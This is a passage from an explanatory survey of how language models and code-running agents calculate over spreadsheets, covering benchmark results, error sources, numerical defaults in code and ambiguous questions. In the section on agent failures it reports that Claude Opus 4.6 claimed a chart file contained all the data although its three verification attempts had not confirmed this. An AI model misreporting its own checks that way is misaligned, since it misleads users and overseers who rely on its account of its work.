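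The kind of question made a large difference:

| Kind of question | Example | All ten configurations | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | What was this company's enterprise value at entry? | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Aggregation | What is the average entry value per fund? | 53.7% | 76.2% |
| Counting | How many companies are in each fund? | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Median | What is the median ratio of net debt to EBITDA for all funds? | 19.6% | 33.3% |

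EBITDA is a measure of profit before interest, tax and write-downs.

Counting went worse than averaging, which is odd because an average requires both a count and a sum. Ravnik and colleagues suspect that models had trouble identifying where one fund ended and the next began. The scoring probably contributed too. If a model misses one company in a fund of 15, its count is off by 6.7%, which is outside the benchmark's 5% tolerance. Its average may still be within 5% of the reference answer because the omission affects both the sum and the count, so the aggregation score may hide missed rows. The looser of the two automatic checks also accepts a list of per-fund results if 75% of the entries match, so a model could get two of eight funds wrong and still pass.

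The median question has at least two readings, because "for all funds" could mean one median across all companies or one for each fund. If the companies in one fund have ratios of 1, 2 and 9, and those in another have ratios of 3 and 4, the median of all five is 3, while the medians of the two funds are 2 and 3.5. Ravnik and colleagues describe their hardest questions as needing "group-level aggregation", which suggests one median per fund. Even the best model got only 11 of 23 right on this question. The paper prints the questions only in shortened form, so the full wording may have been clearer. If it wasn't, some of the models' failures are interpretation errors.

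Accuracy also varied a lot between files, averaging 48.6% on the file with 152 companies and 86.2% on the easiest file, which has about 59. On the largest file, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 82%, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning both dropped to 55%, a difference of six answers out of 22 questions.

File length explains only part of the variation in accuracy, about 30% for the best three models. The models averaged 62.3% on a file with about 22 companies and 70.7% on one with 114. They averaged only 55.2% on another version of the easiest file, which had the same number of companies and funds. Ravnik and colleagues suggest that this version was hard because they had removed the column that named each company's fund, but their appendix lists the same change for the easiest file. The researchers also added a row of averages under each fund in the easiest file, which may have let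 models copy some answers instead of calculating them. They added such averages to one variant of each of four workbooks, and in three of the four, that variant had the highest score.

The models were much better at reading single cells. Four of the best five found every entry value they were asked for, and Ravnik and colleagues point out that one could in principle extract a whole table cell by cell and leave the calculations to ordinary software. They estimate that this would take about 1,500 requests and $100 for a sheet with 100 companies. However, the benchmark has at most three such questions per file, or 72 in all, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of 4%. At that rate, a model would almost never read 152 cells without a mistake.

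Five of the six authors work for Qubera, a company in Zurich. The paper concludes that no model on its own is reliable enough for unsupervised use in finance and that firms will probably need systems that separate reading from calculation. Qubera presumably has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the scores for individual question types support it.

GPT-5 could total lists 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could. But GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, scored only 1.6 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FinSheet-Bench. This suggests that adding up many numbers was not the main difficulty in these spreadsheets.

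### Longer tables and more items

Wolff and Hulsebos varied the size of the tables more systematically, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Even their largest tables were much smaller than the 152-company file, which takes about 44,000 tokens in GPT models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of their five models.

| Table size in tokens | GPT-4o-mini: lookup | GPT-4o-mini: average | GPT-4o-mini: subtraction | Qwen2.5 7B: lookup | Qwen2.5 7B: average | Qwen2.5 7B: subtraction |
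|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42 | 48 | 37 | 49 | 56 | 63 |
| 2,000 | 70 | 40 | 33 | 66 | 36 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 69 | 33 | 37 | 29 | 11 | 7 |
| 8,000 | 64 | 15 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

At 8,000 tokens, Qwen2.5 could hardly find a single cell, so its wrong averages are weak evidence about its arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini's results are more informative. Its accuracy on lookups stayed fairly steady from 2,000 tokens upwards, while its accuracy on averages fell from 40% to 15%, so the extra rows must have done more than make cells harder to find. Its steady score on subtraction is puzzling, because subtraction questions can also involve many rows, as in one about the average difference between an airline's arrival and departure delays. All five models are small or old by now, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform.

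A table with more rows is also a longer text, so the decline could come from the number of rows or from the length. To separate these effects, Chen and colleagues took only items that every model had solved correctly on their own and padded each with irrelevant sentences. The padding raised the average length of an item from 136 to 326 tokens, but success rates barely changed. The number of items had a much larger effect. All sixteen models got noticeably worse above 200 items, and none got more than 40% of its totals right at 1,000 or more.

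Wide tables may still cause errors, because the padding was obviously irrelevant, whereas the neighbouring columns in a spreadsheet contain plausible wrong numbers. The researchers also limited replies to 20,000 tokens, or ten tokens per item at 2,000 items, and that limit may have caused part of the collapse.

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar decline in stronger models. Its benchmark uses long lists in which every line has a short text, a date and a user number. The model has to sort the texts into categories, such as spam and not spam, and then answer questions about how often each category occurs, sometimes only for certain users or dates. As the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90.9 to 62.4 and GPT-5's from 85.6 to 46.4. These scores include partial credit: a count off by one earns 0.75 points and a count off by two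 earns 0.56. The share of exact answers is therefore probably lower than the scores.

Some of the lost points came from missing answers rather than wrong ones. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit before giving an answer on 45% of the questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions and often described the task as impossible. Missing answers lower a benchmark score, but a user would much rather see a refusal than a plausible wrong count.

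*Text Analytics Evaluation Framework* (Shi, Ousidhoum and Camacho-Collados, May 2026) reported that models get worse at numerical questions once a collection has more than 500 items. The tests used sets of 10 to 1,000 social media posts, with questions such as how many posts expressed a certain emotion. The better models answered yes-or-no questions almost as well on large sets as on small ones, but errors in counts and percentages grew in every group of models. When counting, the commercial models were typically off by about a quarter of the number of posts. On one set of posts about hate speech, GPT-5.4-Mini did slightly worse on numerical questions than a fixed guess would have.

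The figure of 500 is not a general limit. Shi and colleagues tested 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 posts, so they couldn't locate the turning point precisely. They also used cheaper models without reasoning and forbade explanations. Chen and colleagues saw clear declines from 200. Judging the tone of a post is harder than reading a number from a cell, so models may well make fewer errors on a table with 500 rows.

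### Missed rows, misread cells and faulty totals

A few experiments can show whether a model got a total wrong because it missed a row, misread a cell, or made a mistake combining values it had read correctly.

Missed rows are visible when a model has to list its result for every item. Chen and colleagues found that in 171 of 4,620 such runs, the model listed only the first few items, almost always when there were 500 or more. It suggested splitting the work into batches in only 27 of these runs.

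A model can also lose track of which rows it has already seen. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3 8B a ledger of 400 records, one at a time, and asked it to flag repeats. In the first half of the ledger, the model mistook a new record for a repeat once in 3,860 cases. In the second half, it did so 39 times in 3,740. It also missed a quarter of the repeats that came 150 records after the original. A model that made both kinds of error while working down a column would skip some rows and count others twice.

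Misread cells may be related to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs how much each earlier token matters for the next one. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that models make mistakes when attention has to pick out the right token among many similar ones. A column of figures contains many similar tokens. The paper derives a formula for the error rate from this idea, and the formula fits the errors observed in several tasks, including some in which the prompt spelled out the method.

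Oolong includes a test of how much misread items matter. Bertsch and colleagues repeated some of their questions with the correct category written on every line, so models only had to find the relevant lines and count them. This is close to counting the spreadsheet rows that have a certain entry. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, depending on the model, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer lists. Most errors must therefore have come from selecting or counting the lines, though the experiment doesn't separate the two.

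The running-sum experiment isolates faulty totals better. Sinha and colleagues found that models were almost perfect, even over long conversations, when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Accuracy slowly declined when the models had to add each given number to their own running total, and it declined faster when they also had to look up the number. The difficulty came from keeping a total while doing something else.

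A wrong running total also tends to stay wrong. Qwen3 8B numbered the records in Serval's ledger for 8,000 steps without a mistake. Serval then raised one of these numbers by ten in the conversation history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and never corrected it. When each new message included a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the right number within two steps. Irrelevant text before each record was enough to make the numbering fail in every run. Serval used the model without reasoning. The results for Qwen3's thinking mode suggest that this may have made the model more dependent on its earlier replies.

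*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) found much the same in a harder calculation, in which a model computed MD5, a checksum for digital files, through a chain of 196 steps that each depend on the one before. Arithmetic errors were rare. Most failed runs went wrong because the model put an intermediate value in the wrong place, or skipped or repeated a step.

Errors that a benchmark labels as calculation errors may have little to do with arithmetic. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) re-examined the results of the FinReason Cup, a contest on financial data. One of the joint winners made 15 errors, and the organisers classified 12 as calculation errors. But 14 of the 15 concerned a single rule that required no calculation, so at least 11 of those 12 were not calculation errors. The system had either accepted a wrong figure from the data or added up figures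 when the question called for a different check.

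## Which errors remain when the model can run code?

When a language model writes a program to add up a column instead of adding the numbers itself, it avoids most arithmetic errors, such as dropping a carry or losing its place after 150 rows. Yet agents that can run code still fail most of the tasks in the hardest spreadsheet benchmarks.

### How program-aided calculation works

Suppose the manager asks for the total profit of the stores that stayed open all quarter. The software around the model passes on the question along with the name of the file, and the model writes a short program:

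```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_csv("stores.csv")
stayed_open = df[df["Note"].isna()]
print(stayed_open["Profit"].sum())
```

The program loads the file with pandas, a Python library for tables. It keeps the rows with an empty Note cell and adds up their profits. The software runs the program in a closed-off environment, and the program prints 50000. The software adds this output to the text that the model reads, and the model reports a total profit of 50,000. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message in the same way and can try again.

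The same program works for three stores or 30,000, so the risk of an arithmetic slip no longer grows with every row. The program can still be wrong, however, and one mistake in it can affect the whole column. This program assumes that a store stayed open only if its Note cell is empty. If the bookkeeper had typed "New manager" next to South, the program would leave South out and print 20000, with no error message.

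Two papers from late 2022, PAL ("program-aided language models") and Program of Thoughts, made this method popular. Earlier methods had models reason and do arithmetic in ordinary sentences. PAL and Program of Thoughts had them write code instead. Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) note in *FinVeriQA* that this avoids many of the errors in written reasoning. Today's agents extend the method by reading one program's output before writing the next.

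### Arithmetic with and without Python

Rajpurohit and colleagues also measured how often models make mistakes when they calculate directly. They generated 100 financial problems of eight types, including profit margins, earnings per share and quarter-to-quarter changes, and told three models to reply with only the number. An answer passed if it was within 0.1 or 1% of the value Python computed.

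| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Python | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 49 of 50 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72 of 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 29 of 100 |

Mistral-7B, a small open model first released in 2023, got every gross margin and every quarterly or yearly percentage change wrong. For example, when an amount fell 9.44%, from $25.64 billion to $23.22 billion, the model's answer was a rise of 6.83%. The newer Ministral 3 8B got margins right but sometimes dropped the minus sign from a decline. GPT-5 made one mistake, calculating an average of three quarters as 24.71 instead of 24.05. It was tested on only 50 problems, so its true error rate could still be as high as 10%.

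Python scored 100% because the reference answers were computed with Python. The researchers also wrote the formulas themselves, so no model had to turn a question into code. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a model that writes its own program gets the right answer.

The researchers' full prototype gave a wrong answer even though its arithmetic was correct. They asked it, "How did NVIDIA's revenue and margins change last quarter?" Its reply gave revenue as $7.10 billion, up 7.6% from $6.60 billion, and the percentage was right. But the figures came from a sample file about AMD, a competitor, which the unfinished prototype still loaded for such questions. The reply presented them as NVIDIA's and left out margins. An automatic check approved the reply because every number matched a computed result. The researchers found the same weakness when they planted wrong figures to test the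 check.

### Scores on real files

Agents doing workplace tasks have to find the right numbers before they can calculate anything. In the benchmark GDP.xlsx, 58 of the 70 requests never use the word "tab" or "sheet", and the files contain 2.18 million filled cells in total. Garre and colleagues tested 20 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, with five attempts per request. Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of its attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%, and the median configuration passed 19.3%.

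The choice of requests lowers these scores, because the professionals who wrote the requests started from tasks that leading models had already failed. The benchmark therefore probably contains few easy cases, and the best agent's 38.3% pass rate doesn't mean that it would fail at 62% of ordinary office work.

The strict marking lowers the scores further. The 70 requests have 791 criteria in total, or about 11 each. If a reply had an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria, it would meet all of them only 40% of the time. A model with a low score may therefore give mostly correct replies. This calculation is rough, since overlooking one tab can make a reply fail several criteria at once. The researchers also excluded attempts that crashed or ran past the one-hour limit, which may have raised the scores.

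Scores on GDP.xlsx have risen quickly. Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini 3.1 Pro must have passed only about 10% of its attempts.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), published in June, tests whether agents can edit a workbook as well as read it. Finance professionals built its 321 tasks from company reports and filings. In template tasks, the agent completes a small spreadsheet, and in financial modelling tasks it fills gaps in a large model with many linked sheets. Debugging tasks contain planted errors, and the agent isn't told where they are or what kind. Another 24 tasks ask for charts. The best of the eight models was Claude Opus 4.6, with these results on the tasks that don't involve charts:

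| Type of task | Number of tasks | Average cells to change | Cells correct | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97 | 66 | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial modelling | 100 | 1,165 | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Debugging | 100 | 657 | 50.4% | 12.0% |

The model's overall score was 34.89%. A task counts as correct only if every cell in the workbook matches the reference version, including cells the agent should have left unchanged. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 90% of cells right would practically never complete a task with 1,165 cells. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 34 of the 100 modelling tasks, so its mistakes must be heavily clustered. This is plausible because an agent usually fills a whole row with copies of one formula, so an error in that formula makes the whole row wrong.

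In debugging, success depended on the kind of error. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 87% of the affected cells when the error was a wrong plus or minus sign, but only 40% for double counting and 27% for averages over the wrong range. Cells that showed an error message such as #REF! were the hardest to repair, and the best model repaired only 22% of them. These cells are easy to spot, but the cause may lie several sheets away.

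As of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still led the official leaderboard for Ma, Zhang and colleagues' *SpreadsheetBench*, where all eight entries were dated 26 March. Judging by the gains on GDP.xlsx, the leading models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

The first version of SpreadsheetBench, which uses questions from Excel forums, is much closer to solved. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports that an agent from the software company GRID scored 91.25% on a set of 400 verified tasks. GPT for Work reports 370 correct answers on the same set in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*. Both companies are describing their own products. GPT for Work calls 19 of its 30 misses "debatable" and the other 11 wrong, so some of the remaining gap may come from disagreement with the reference answers.

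*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes et al., 2025), a benchmark from Hugging Face and the payments company Adyen, tests whether agents can apply written rules to data. The agent gets a table of more than 138,000 card payments, a file with over 1,000 fees and a manual that explains when each fee applies. The 72 easy tasks mostly need a single table, while the 378 hard ones usually require the manual and several files. In the original tests, the best score on the hard tasks was 14.55%, by o4-mini, which got 76.4% of the easy tasks right.

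Scores have risen since then. DS-STAR, an agent from Google, led the leaderboard in September 2025, according to sysdesign-wiki's *DABStep*. Wizwand's *data analysis*, a list of benchmark results, gives its score on the hard tasks as 45.24%. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced in *Build an Agent That Thinks Like a Data Scientist* (2026) that its agent, which generates reusable tools, had taken first place, so the top score by then was presumably above 45%. By August, Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard* had stopped validating new entries because a second version of the benchmark was about to launch.

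These gains may overstate how much agents have improved in general. The 378 hard tasks are variations on only 23 questions, with different months, shops or thresholds. An agent that works out how to answer one of the 23 can gain many points at once.

### Where agents that run code go wrong

Code takes over only the computation, which is one of the five stages between a request and a reply. The agent still has to interpret the request, find the cells, choose the formula and report the result.

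SpreadsheetBench 2 examines failed runs by Claude Opus 4.6, defines six classes of failure, and uses another agent, Claude Code, to sort the runs into them. The table matches these classes to the five stages.

| Class of failure | What the agent did | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Pursued the wrong goal | Interpreting |
| Insufficient inspection | Made changes before it had seen enough of the workbook | Finding |
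| Wrong target selection | Made the right kind of change in the wrong cells | Finding |
| Format or output error | Had the right values but gave them in the wrong form, or produced an invalid file | Reporting |
| Turn limit exceeded | Used up its 50 turns | None |
| Other | Failed for a rare or unclear reason | None |

Insufficient inspection and wrong target selection were the most common. None of the classes is for arithmetic errors.

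One request in GDP.xlsx shows how an agent can miss part of an answer. The agent had to make a table of tenancies with either a rent discount about to end or a break clause that someone could still use to end the lease early. Muse Spark 1.3 correctly listed six tenancies, all with discounts about to end. It left out three that qualified only through a break clause, because those clauses were on a separate tab, where a filter also hid one of the three. A landlord relying on the table would have missed a third of the qualifying tenancies.

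Garre and colleagues found similar gaps in the three other failures they analysed. GPT-6 Astra left out five of eight codes in a medical data dictionary. In another workbook, it stated that the file didn't identify who was handling a product certification, although that information was on another tab. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong electrical cabinet because the label of the right one appeared only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet. A few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and image in a workbook, so the agents could have found the missing evidence if they had kept looking.

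An agent can also find the right information and then fail to use it. In one debugging task, Claude Opus 4.6 identified three places where a company's financial model counted an amount twice. It fixed two and left the third because it wasn't sure that one was a mistake.

Egg and colleagues describe a similar failure by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to list the fees that applied to a shop on 10 January 2023. The agent read the manual, found the shop's 37 payments for that day, and wrote a program that checked five properties of each fee. According to the manual, some fees also depend on the shop's fraud rate and other figures for the month, but the agent never calculated these, and its list of 32 fees included some that didn't apply. Egg and colleagues observed that agents usually follow a formula that the manual states outright, but often fail when they have to combine several rules or work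 out what a rule implies.

Choosing the formula can be hard even when all the data is in one small table. For *SleuthBench*, Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) planted patterns in tables of 1,000 rows and asked six models to find them with Python. The models correctly answered 83.8% of questions about faulty data, such as a label that stood for missing values, but only 41.9% of questions about how some columns influence another, such as the value at which an effect peaks. Accuracy on the second kind rose to 68.0% when the researchers also supplied precomputed statistics about the table. The models could run code with or without these statistics, so much of the difficulty must have been in deciding which analysis to run.

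In a modelling task about Procter & Gamble, Claude Opus 4.6 had to calculate the debt-to-equity ratio. It copied the numerator of a neighbouring formula, which added short-term and long-term borrowing, and got 0.46 for one period. The reference answer, 0.23, counted only long-term borrowing. The researchers classified this as wrong target selection, but analysts use both versions of the ratio, so it looks more like an interpretation error. The error occurred even though the benchmark's builders required each task to have a single solution and had two finance professionals solve each task independently.

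This classification may help explain why benchmarks disagree about which failures are most common. SpreadsheetBench 2 has no class for wrong formulas, so these errors fall into its other classes. hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents* reports that wrong plans and faulty programs caused more failures than choosing the wrong data in the Data Agent Benchmark, which spreads each task's data across at least two database systems. Agents often kept to their initial plan even after the data contradicted it.

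Error messages help with only some of these failures, because a program that no longer crashes may still use the wrong cells. The weakest model in SpreadsheetBench 2, MiniMax M2.5, ran into at least one error on most template tasks. It fixed at least one error in 72% of those cases but completed only 7% of them correctly.

Some agents reach the right result and then report it incorrectly or in the wrong format. In Google's addition test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes miscopied the output of its own script. Agents in DABstep lost points for rounding incorrectly or writing a sentence where the task required a number. An agent can also misreport its own checks. Claude Opus 4.6 tried three times to verify a chart without confirming that it was right, but still stated that the file contained all the data.

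### Numerical conventions in code

Code almost never makes an arithmetic slip, but programming languages and libraries have their own rules for handling numbers. Python stores most decimal fractions as close approximations, known as floating-point numbers, so 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. In a total of ordinary business size, the difference is far below a cent, and Egg and colleagues allow for it with a small tolerance in their marking. The difference matters more when a program compares numbers. Checking whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 gives "false", and a rule that depends on that check will fail.

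Blank cells can change a result much more. If the bookkeeper had left West's profit blank, pandas would skip it and give an average profit of 25,000 for the other two stores. Counting the blank as zero would give 16,667. In Excel, AVERAGE skips blank cells, but a formula that adds the three cells with plus signs treats a blank as zero.

In a banking model from SpreadsheetBench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 filled in blank cells that other formulas had been treating as zero, which broke some formulas that had worked before. It also wrote standard textbook formulas without checking which rows they should refer to in this workbook. Only three of the 73 cells were correct.

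Some defaults can remove data without warning. When pandas reads a CSV file, it treats the text "NA" as a missing value. If a sales table uses NA for North America, a program that totals revenue by region will leave out North America, because pandas also drops rows whose group name is missing by default. The program runs normally, and the remaining totals are correct.

Programs can also give different results for the same standard operation. Python's `round` function turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, while Excel's ROUND gives 3. For the standard deviation of 10, 12 and 14, pandas gives 2, and NumPy, another common Python library, gives about 1.63. By default, pandas divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of values, while NumPy divides it by the number of values. An agent that switches from one library to the other can change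 the answer without changing the data or the name of the calculation.

### The COPILOT function in Excel

Microsoft's COPILOT function brought direct calculation into the spreadsheet. A user could type a request and a range of cells, as in `=COPILOT("Classify this feedback", D4:D18)`, and the model's reply would appear in the sheet. This suits work with text, such as sorting customer comments. But if a user asked for a total, the formula behind the number would contain only the request and the range, with no calculation to check, whereas `=SUM(B2:B4)` shows which cells Excel added.

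Microsoft advised against using the function for any task that needed accuracy or reproducibility. It withdrew the function in September 2026, but companies drop trial features for many reasons, including cost and low use, so the withdrawal doesn't show that the function was too inaccurate.

Other AI products for spreadsheets can write formulas into the workbook and leave the arithmetic to the spreadsheet program, but the formulas may still be wrong. *SpreadsheetBench 2* tested four such products by hand on 30 difficult tasks, ten each from modelling, debugging and charts. The four included ChatGPT for Excel and Claude for Excel, which did best with 15.4%. None of them beat the leading models running in the benchmark's own software, although 30 tasks are too few to rank the products reliably.

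## Why can one question about a table have several correct answers?

An agent that reads every cell correctly and makes no arithmetic errors can still give the manager with three stores several different numbers. When asking for "our average profit margin last quarter", the manager didn't specify whether to include West, which closed during the quarter, or what kind of average to use. Two ways of treating West and three kinds of average make six readings:

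| Calculation | All three stores | Without West |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the stores' margins | 21.7% | 15.0% |
| Pooled margin (total profit divided by total revenue) | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Median of the stores' margins | 20.0% | 15.0% |

The margins are 20% for North, 10% for South and 35% for West, so their mean is 65 / 3, or 21.7%. The pooled margin is 67,500 / 450,000, or 15.0%. It is also an average of the three margins, but it weights each store by its revenue:

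(100/450) × 20% + (300/450) × 10% + (50/450) × 35% = 15.0%

South brings in two-thirds of the revenue, so its low margin lowers the pooled margin. A bank that wants to know how much of the company's revenue becomes profit needs the pooled margin. A manager comparing how well the stores are run may prefer the mean or the median, and a manager planning next year's budget will probably leave West out.

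Three of the six readings give 15.0%, so matching figures don't prove that two calculations used the same definition. For example, the finance department might pool all three stores while a model averages the margins of North and South. Both would get 15.0%, but if West's profit had been 22,000 instead of 17,500, the finance department would have got 16.0% and the model would still have got 15.0%. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which tests agents that can ask the user questions before querying a database, calls a correct answer an "ungrounded success" if it leaves at least one ambiguity unresolved.

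A change in a percentage can be reported in percentage points or as a relative change. If the margin was 12% a year earlier, 15% is a rise of 3 percentage points (15 − 12) or of 25% (3 / 12). "Up 3%" would be wrong, because 3% more than 12% is only 12.36%. The margin must also be defined the same way in both years. If last year's 12% was a pooled margin and the model compares it with this year's mean of 21.7%, most of the apparent rise comes from the change of definition.

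### What a request can leave open

The store question leaves open the scope, meaning which rows, entities and dates to include, and the kind of average. Other requests leave other choices open:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | "Our stores" may or may not include one that closed during the quarter. |
| Grain (what one row or counted unit stands for) | A file with one row per product ordered has 500 rows but only 200 orders. |
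| Formula | "Profit" may be profit before or after tax. |
| Weighting | Each store may count equally (21.7%) or in proportion to its revenue (15.0%). |
| Denominator | A machine that makes 50 parts an hour is 25% faster than one that makes 40, but the second is only 20% slower than the first. |
| Time anchor | On 5 December, "the last 12 months" may end that day or on 30 November. |
| Missing values | Of 100 customers, 60 answered a survey and 45 were satisfied, which is 75% of those who answered or 45% of all customers. |
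| Duplicates | A customer who bought twice may count once or twice in "How many customers did we serve?" |
| Units | A revenue of 450 may be in dollars or thousands of dollars. |
| Sign | A fall in profit from 20,000 to 18,000 may appear as 10% or −10%. |
| Rounding | Margins of 12.4% and 12.6% differ by 0.2 points, or by 1 point if the model rounds them first. |

Eleven choices with two options each would allow 2,048 (2¹¹) different calculations. Most of them give the same answer on any particular table. For example, it doesn't matter how a model treats blank cells if there are none. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) therefore call a choice material only if changing it moves the answer by more than the reporting tolerance.

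The question "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?", about an Indian mutual fund, has at least five defensible answers, from 13.66% to 15.67% a year. The fund comes in two versions that hold the same investments but charge different fees. Over the same three years, one returned 14.72% a year and the other 13.97%, a difference of about 29,300 rupees on an investment of one million rupees. The other answers depend on whether the investor paid in monthly or all at once, whether the fund paid out income, and whether the period is three years or five.

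Some choices that a question leaves open have nothing to do with the table. Yadav and colleagues list 14 such choices for financial questions, including the investor's tax status and which year's tax rules apply. *ABISS* (2026), a benchmark for database questions, has a category for requests that depend on a fact only the user can supply, such as their department.

Grammar can also leave the scope open. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, the difference comes down to a pair of brackets:

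```sql
(genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller') AND budget = 20
 genre = 'Horror' OR genre = 'Thriller'  AND budget = 20
```

The second line returns every horror film, whatever its budget, because SQL evaluates AND before OR.

### Nine definitions of a quantile

Even a technical term such as "quantile" can refer to more than one formula. A quantile is a value that a given share of the data lies below. For example, a quarter of the data lies below the lower quartile. In 1996 the statisticians Hyndman and Fan identified nine definitions of a sample quantile in common statistical software. According to SAS's *Sample quantiles* (2017), three of these use rounding and six interpolate between neighbouring values.

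*Quartiles in Elementary Statistics* (Langford, 2006) shows that the lower quartile of the numbers 1 to 5 is 2, 1.5 or 1.75, depending on the method. Excel's method sorts the *n* values and takes the one at position (*n* − 1)/4 + 1, while the statistics program Minitab uses position (*n* + 1)/4. For the store margins of 10%, 20% and 35%, Excel's position is 1.5, halfway between the first two values, so the lower quartile is 15%. Minitab's position is 1, which gives 10%. Excel has since added a second function, QUARTILE.EXC, that uses Minitab's rule.

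These differences are usually small in large data sets, but they matter when a decision depends on a cutoff. Langford quotes an example from Freund and Perles in which a company pays bonuses to salespeople in the top quarter and fires those in the bottom quarter. SAS (2021) describes a programmer puzzled that a SAS program and a colleague's R program gave different quantiles for the same few numbers. The results differed because the two languages use different default definitions of a quantile.

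Defaults can also make one programming language harder for a model than another. Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL*, had models answer the same questions by writing SQL and Python. A small Qwen model got 53% right in SQL and 36% in Python. Hu and colleagues attribute such gaps partly to built-in database rules, such as those for missing values, which a Python program has to spell out.

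### Questions with one answer, several or none

People leave things out because they expect the listener to fill them in. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, build a framework on this idea. They call a question cooperative if the information needed for at least one valid reading is stated or can reasonably be inferred. "What is the average summer temperature in Copenhagen?" is cooperative, although the system has to choose the years and decide which months count as summer. "What is the average temperature?" is uncooperative, because there is no convention for inferring which place the user means.

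A cooperative question is unambiguous if only one reading remains after the system applies common conventions. For instance, "the highest mountain" normally means the highest in the world. But a user who asks about the "relationship" between two columns leaves the system to choose among several measures of correlation.

By this standard the manager's question is cooperative but ambiguous. Gomm and colleagues regard such gaps as a feature because they let the user delegate decisions. That makes sense when the user knows there is a decision to make. A manager who has never compared a pooled margin with a mean of margins hasn't knowingly delegated anything, and will probably mistake the model's choice for a fact about the stores. Gomm and colleagues also want systems to disclose their choices, which would help such a manager.

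They then used GPT-5 to classify up to 500 questions from each of 15 benchmarks. Only a small fraction of the questions were unambiguous, and the share was especially low in DA-Eval and DA-Code, which test complex analysis. Many questions described a clear procedure but didn't specify which data to use. Most of the benchmarks still accept only one answer, so a low score may reflect poor execution or a different choice. A data scientist who reviewed 148 of the classifications agreed with the overall label in 95% of cases, but saw GPT-5's labels first, which may have raised the agreement.

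The test was also strict because it assumed that the system has to find the right data among all the tables in the world and can't ask anything. A question about "the employees" fails that test, but it may be clear to someone who has just received a staff list. The finding therefore overstates the ambiguity of questions about an attached spreadsheet, though attaching the file doesn't settle whether to use a mean or a pooled margin.

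A known database can even add ambiguity, because the user's words may fit several parts of it. To test this, Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity*, created AmbiQT. It is a benchmark for text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question in ordinary language into an SQL query. Each of its 3,046 questions has two valid queries, and the ambiguity takes one of four forms:

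- **Columns (1,240 questions):** the "capacity" of an arena may be its seating or its standing capacity.
- **Tables (1,417):** a database may have two tables that both fit the word "singers".
- **Joins (288):** one table has a person's email address and another the postal address, so a request for the "address" may or may not require both tables.
- **Precomputed totals (101):** a state's "total rice production" may already be in a single cell, or the query may have to add up many rows.

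The systems that Bhaskar and colleagues tested, including ChatGPT, seldom produced both valid queries in their top five. Their other queries were mostly small rewordings of the first. The models were from 2023, and the researchers created the ambiguities by changing databases from an older benchmark.

### How models handle an open choice

Yadav and colleagues tested newer models. In their first experiment, a lookup tool returned a single, vaguely labeled figure that was not the one the user had asked for. In one case, the user asked for the net inflow into equity funds, meaning the money investors put in minus the money they took out. The tool returned 84,955, the month's change in the funds' total assets, under the label "growth". GPT-4.1 reported this as the net inflow, which was nearly three times the true figure of 29,329.

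When the tool's label was vague, three models gave wrong answers in 96 of 126 cases. When the tool returned every candidate figure with a clear label, they were wrong in only 7 of 126. GPT-6.1 Sol gave only 38 wrong answers out of 126 with the vague label, and it mostly pointed out the problem or asked the user. The prompt probably contributed to the errors, since it told the models to use any data they received. Yadav and colleagues say their studies show how such failures arise, not how often they occur.

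In a second experiment, the researchers gave eleven current models the returns of both versions of each fund, with correct labels. Most models listed both returns when the user hadn't specified a version. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol mentioned that the question left the version open in every answer that the researchers could classify reliably. But the layout of the table affected which return the models put first, and a reader in a hurry might take only that number. In 130 of 145 answers that gave both returns, the first one came from the first column, and swapping the columns reversed the order in 61 of 84 matched pairs.

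These results suggest that the best current models can recognise an open choice when the alternatives are listed, but spreadsheets rarely list them. The store table has no column of pooled margins next to a column of simple ones, so the model has to identify both calculations itself, and it may choose a different one the next time someone asks.

### What ambiguity does to benchmark scores

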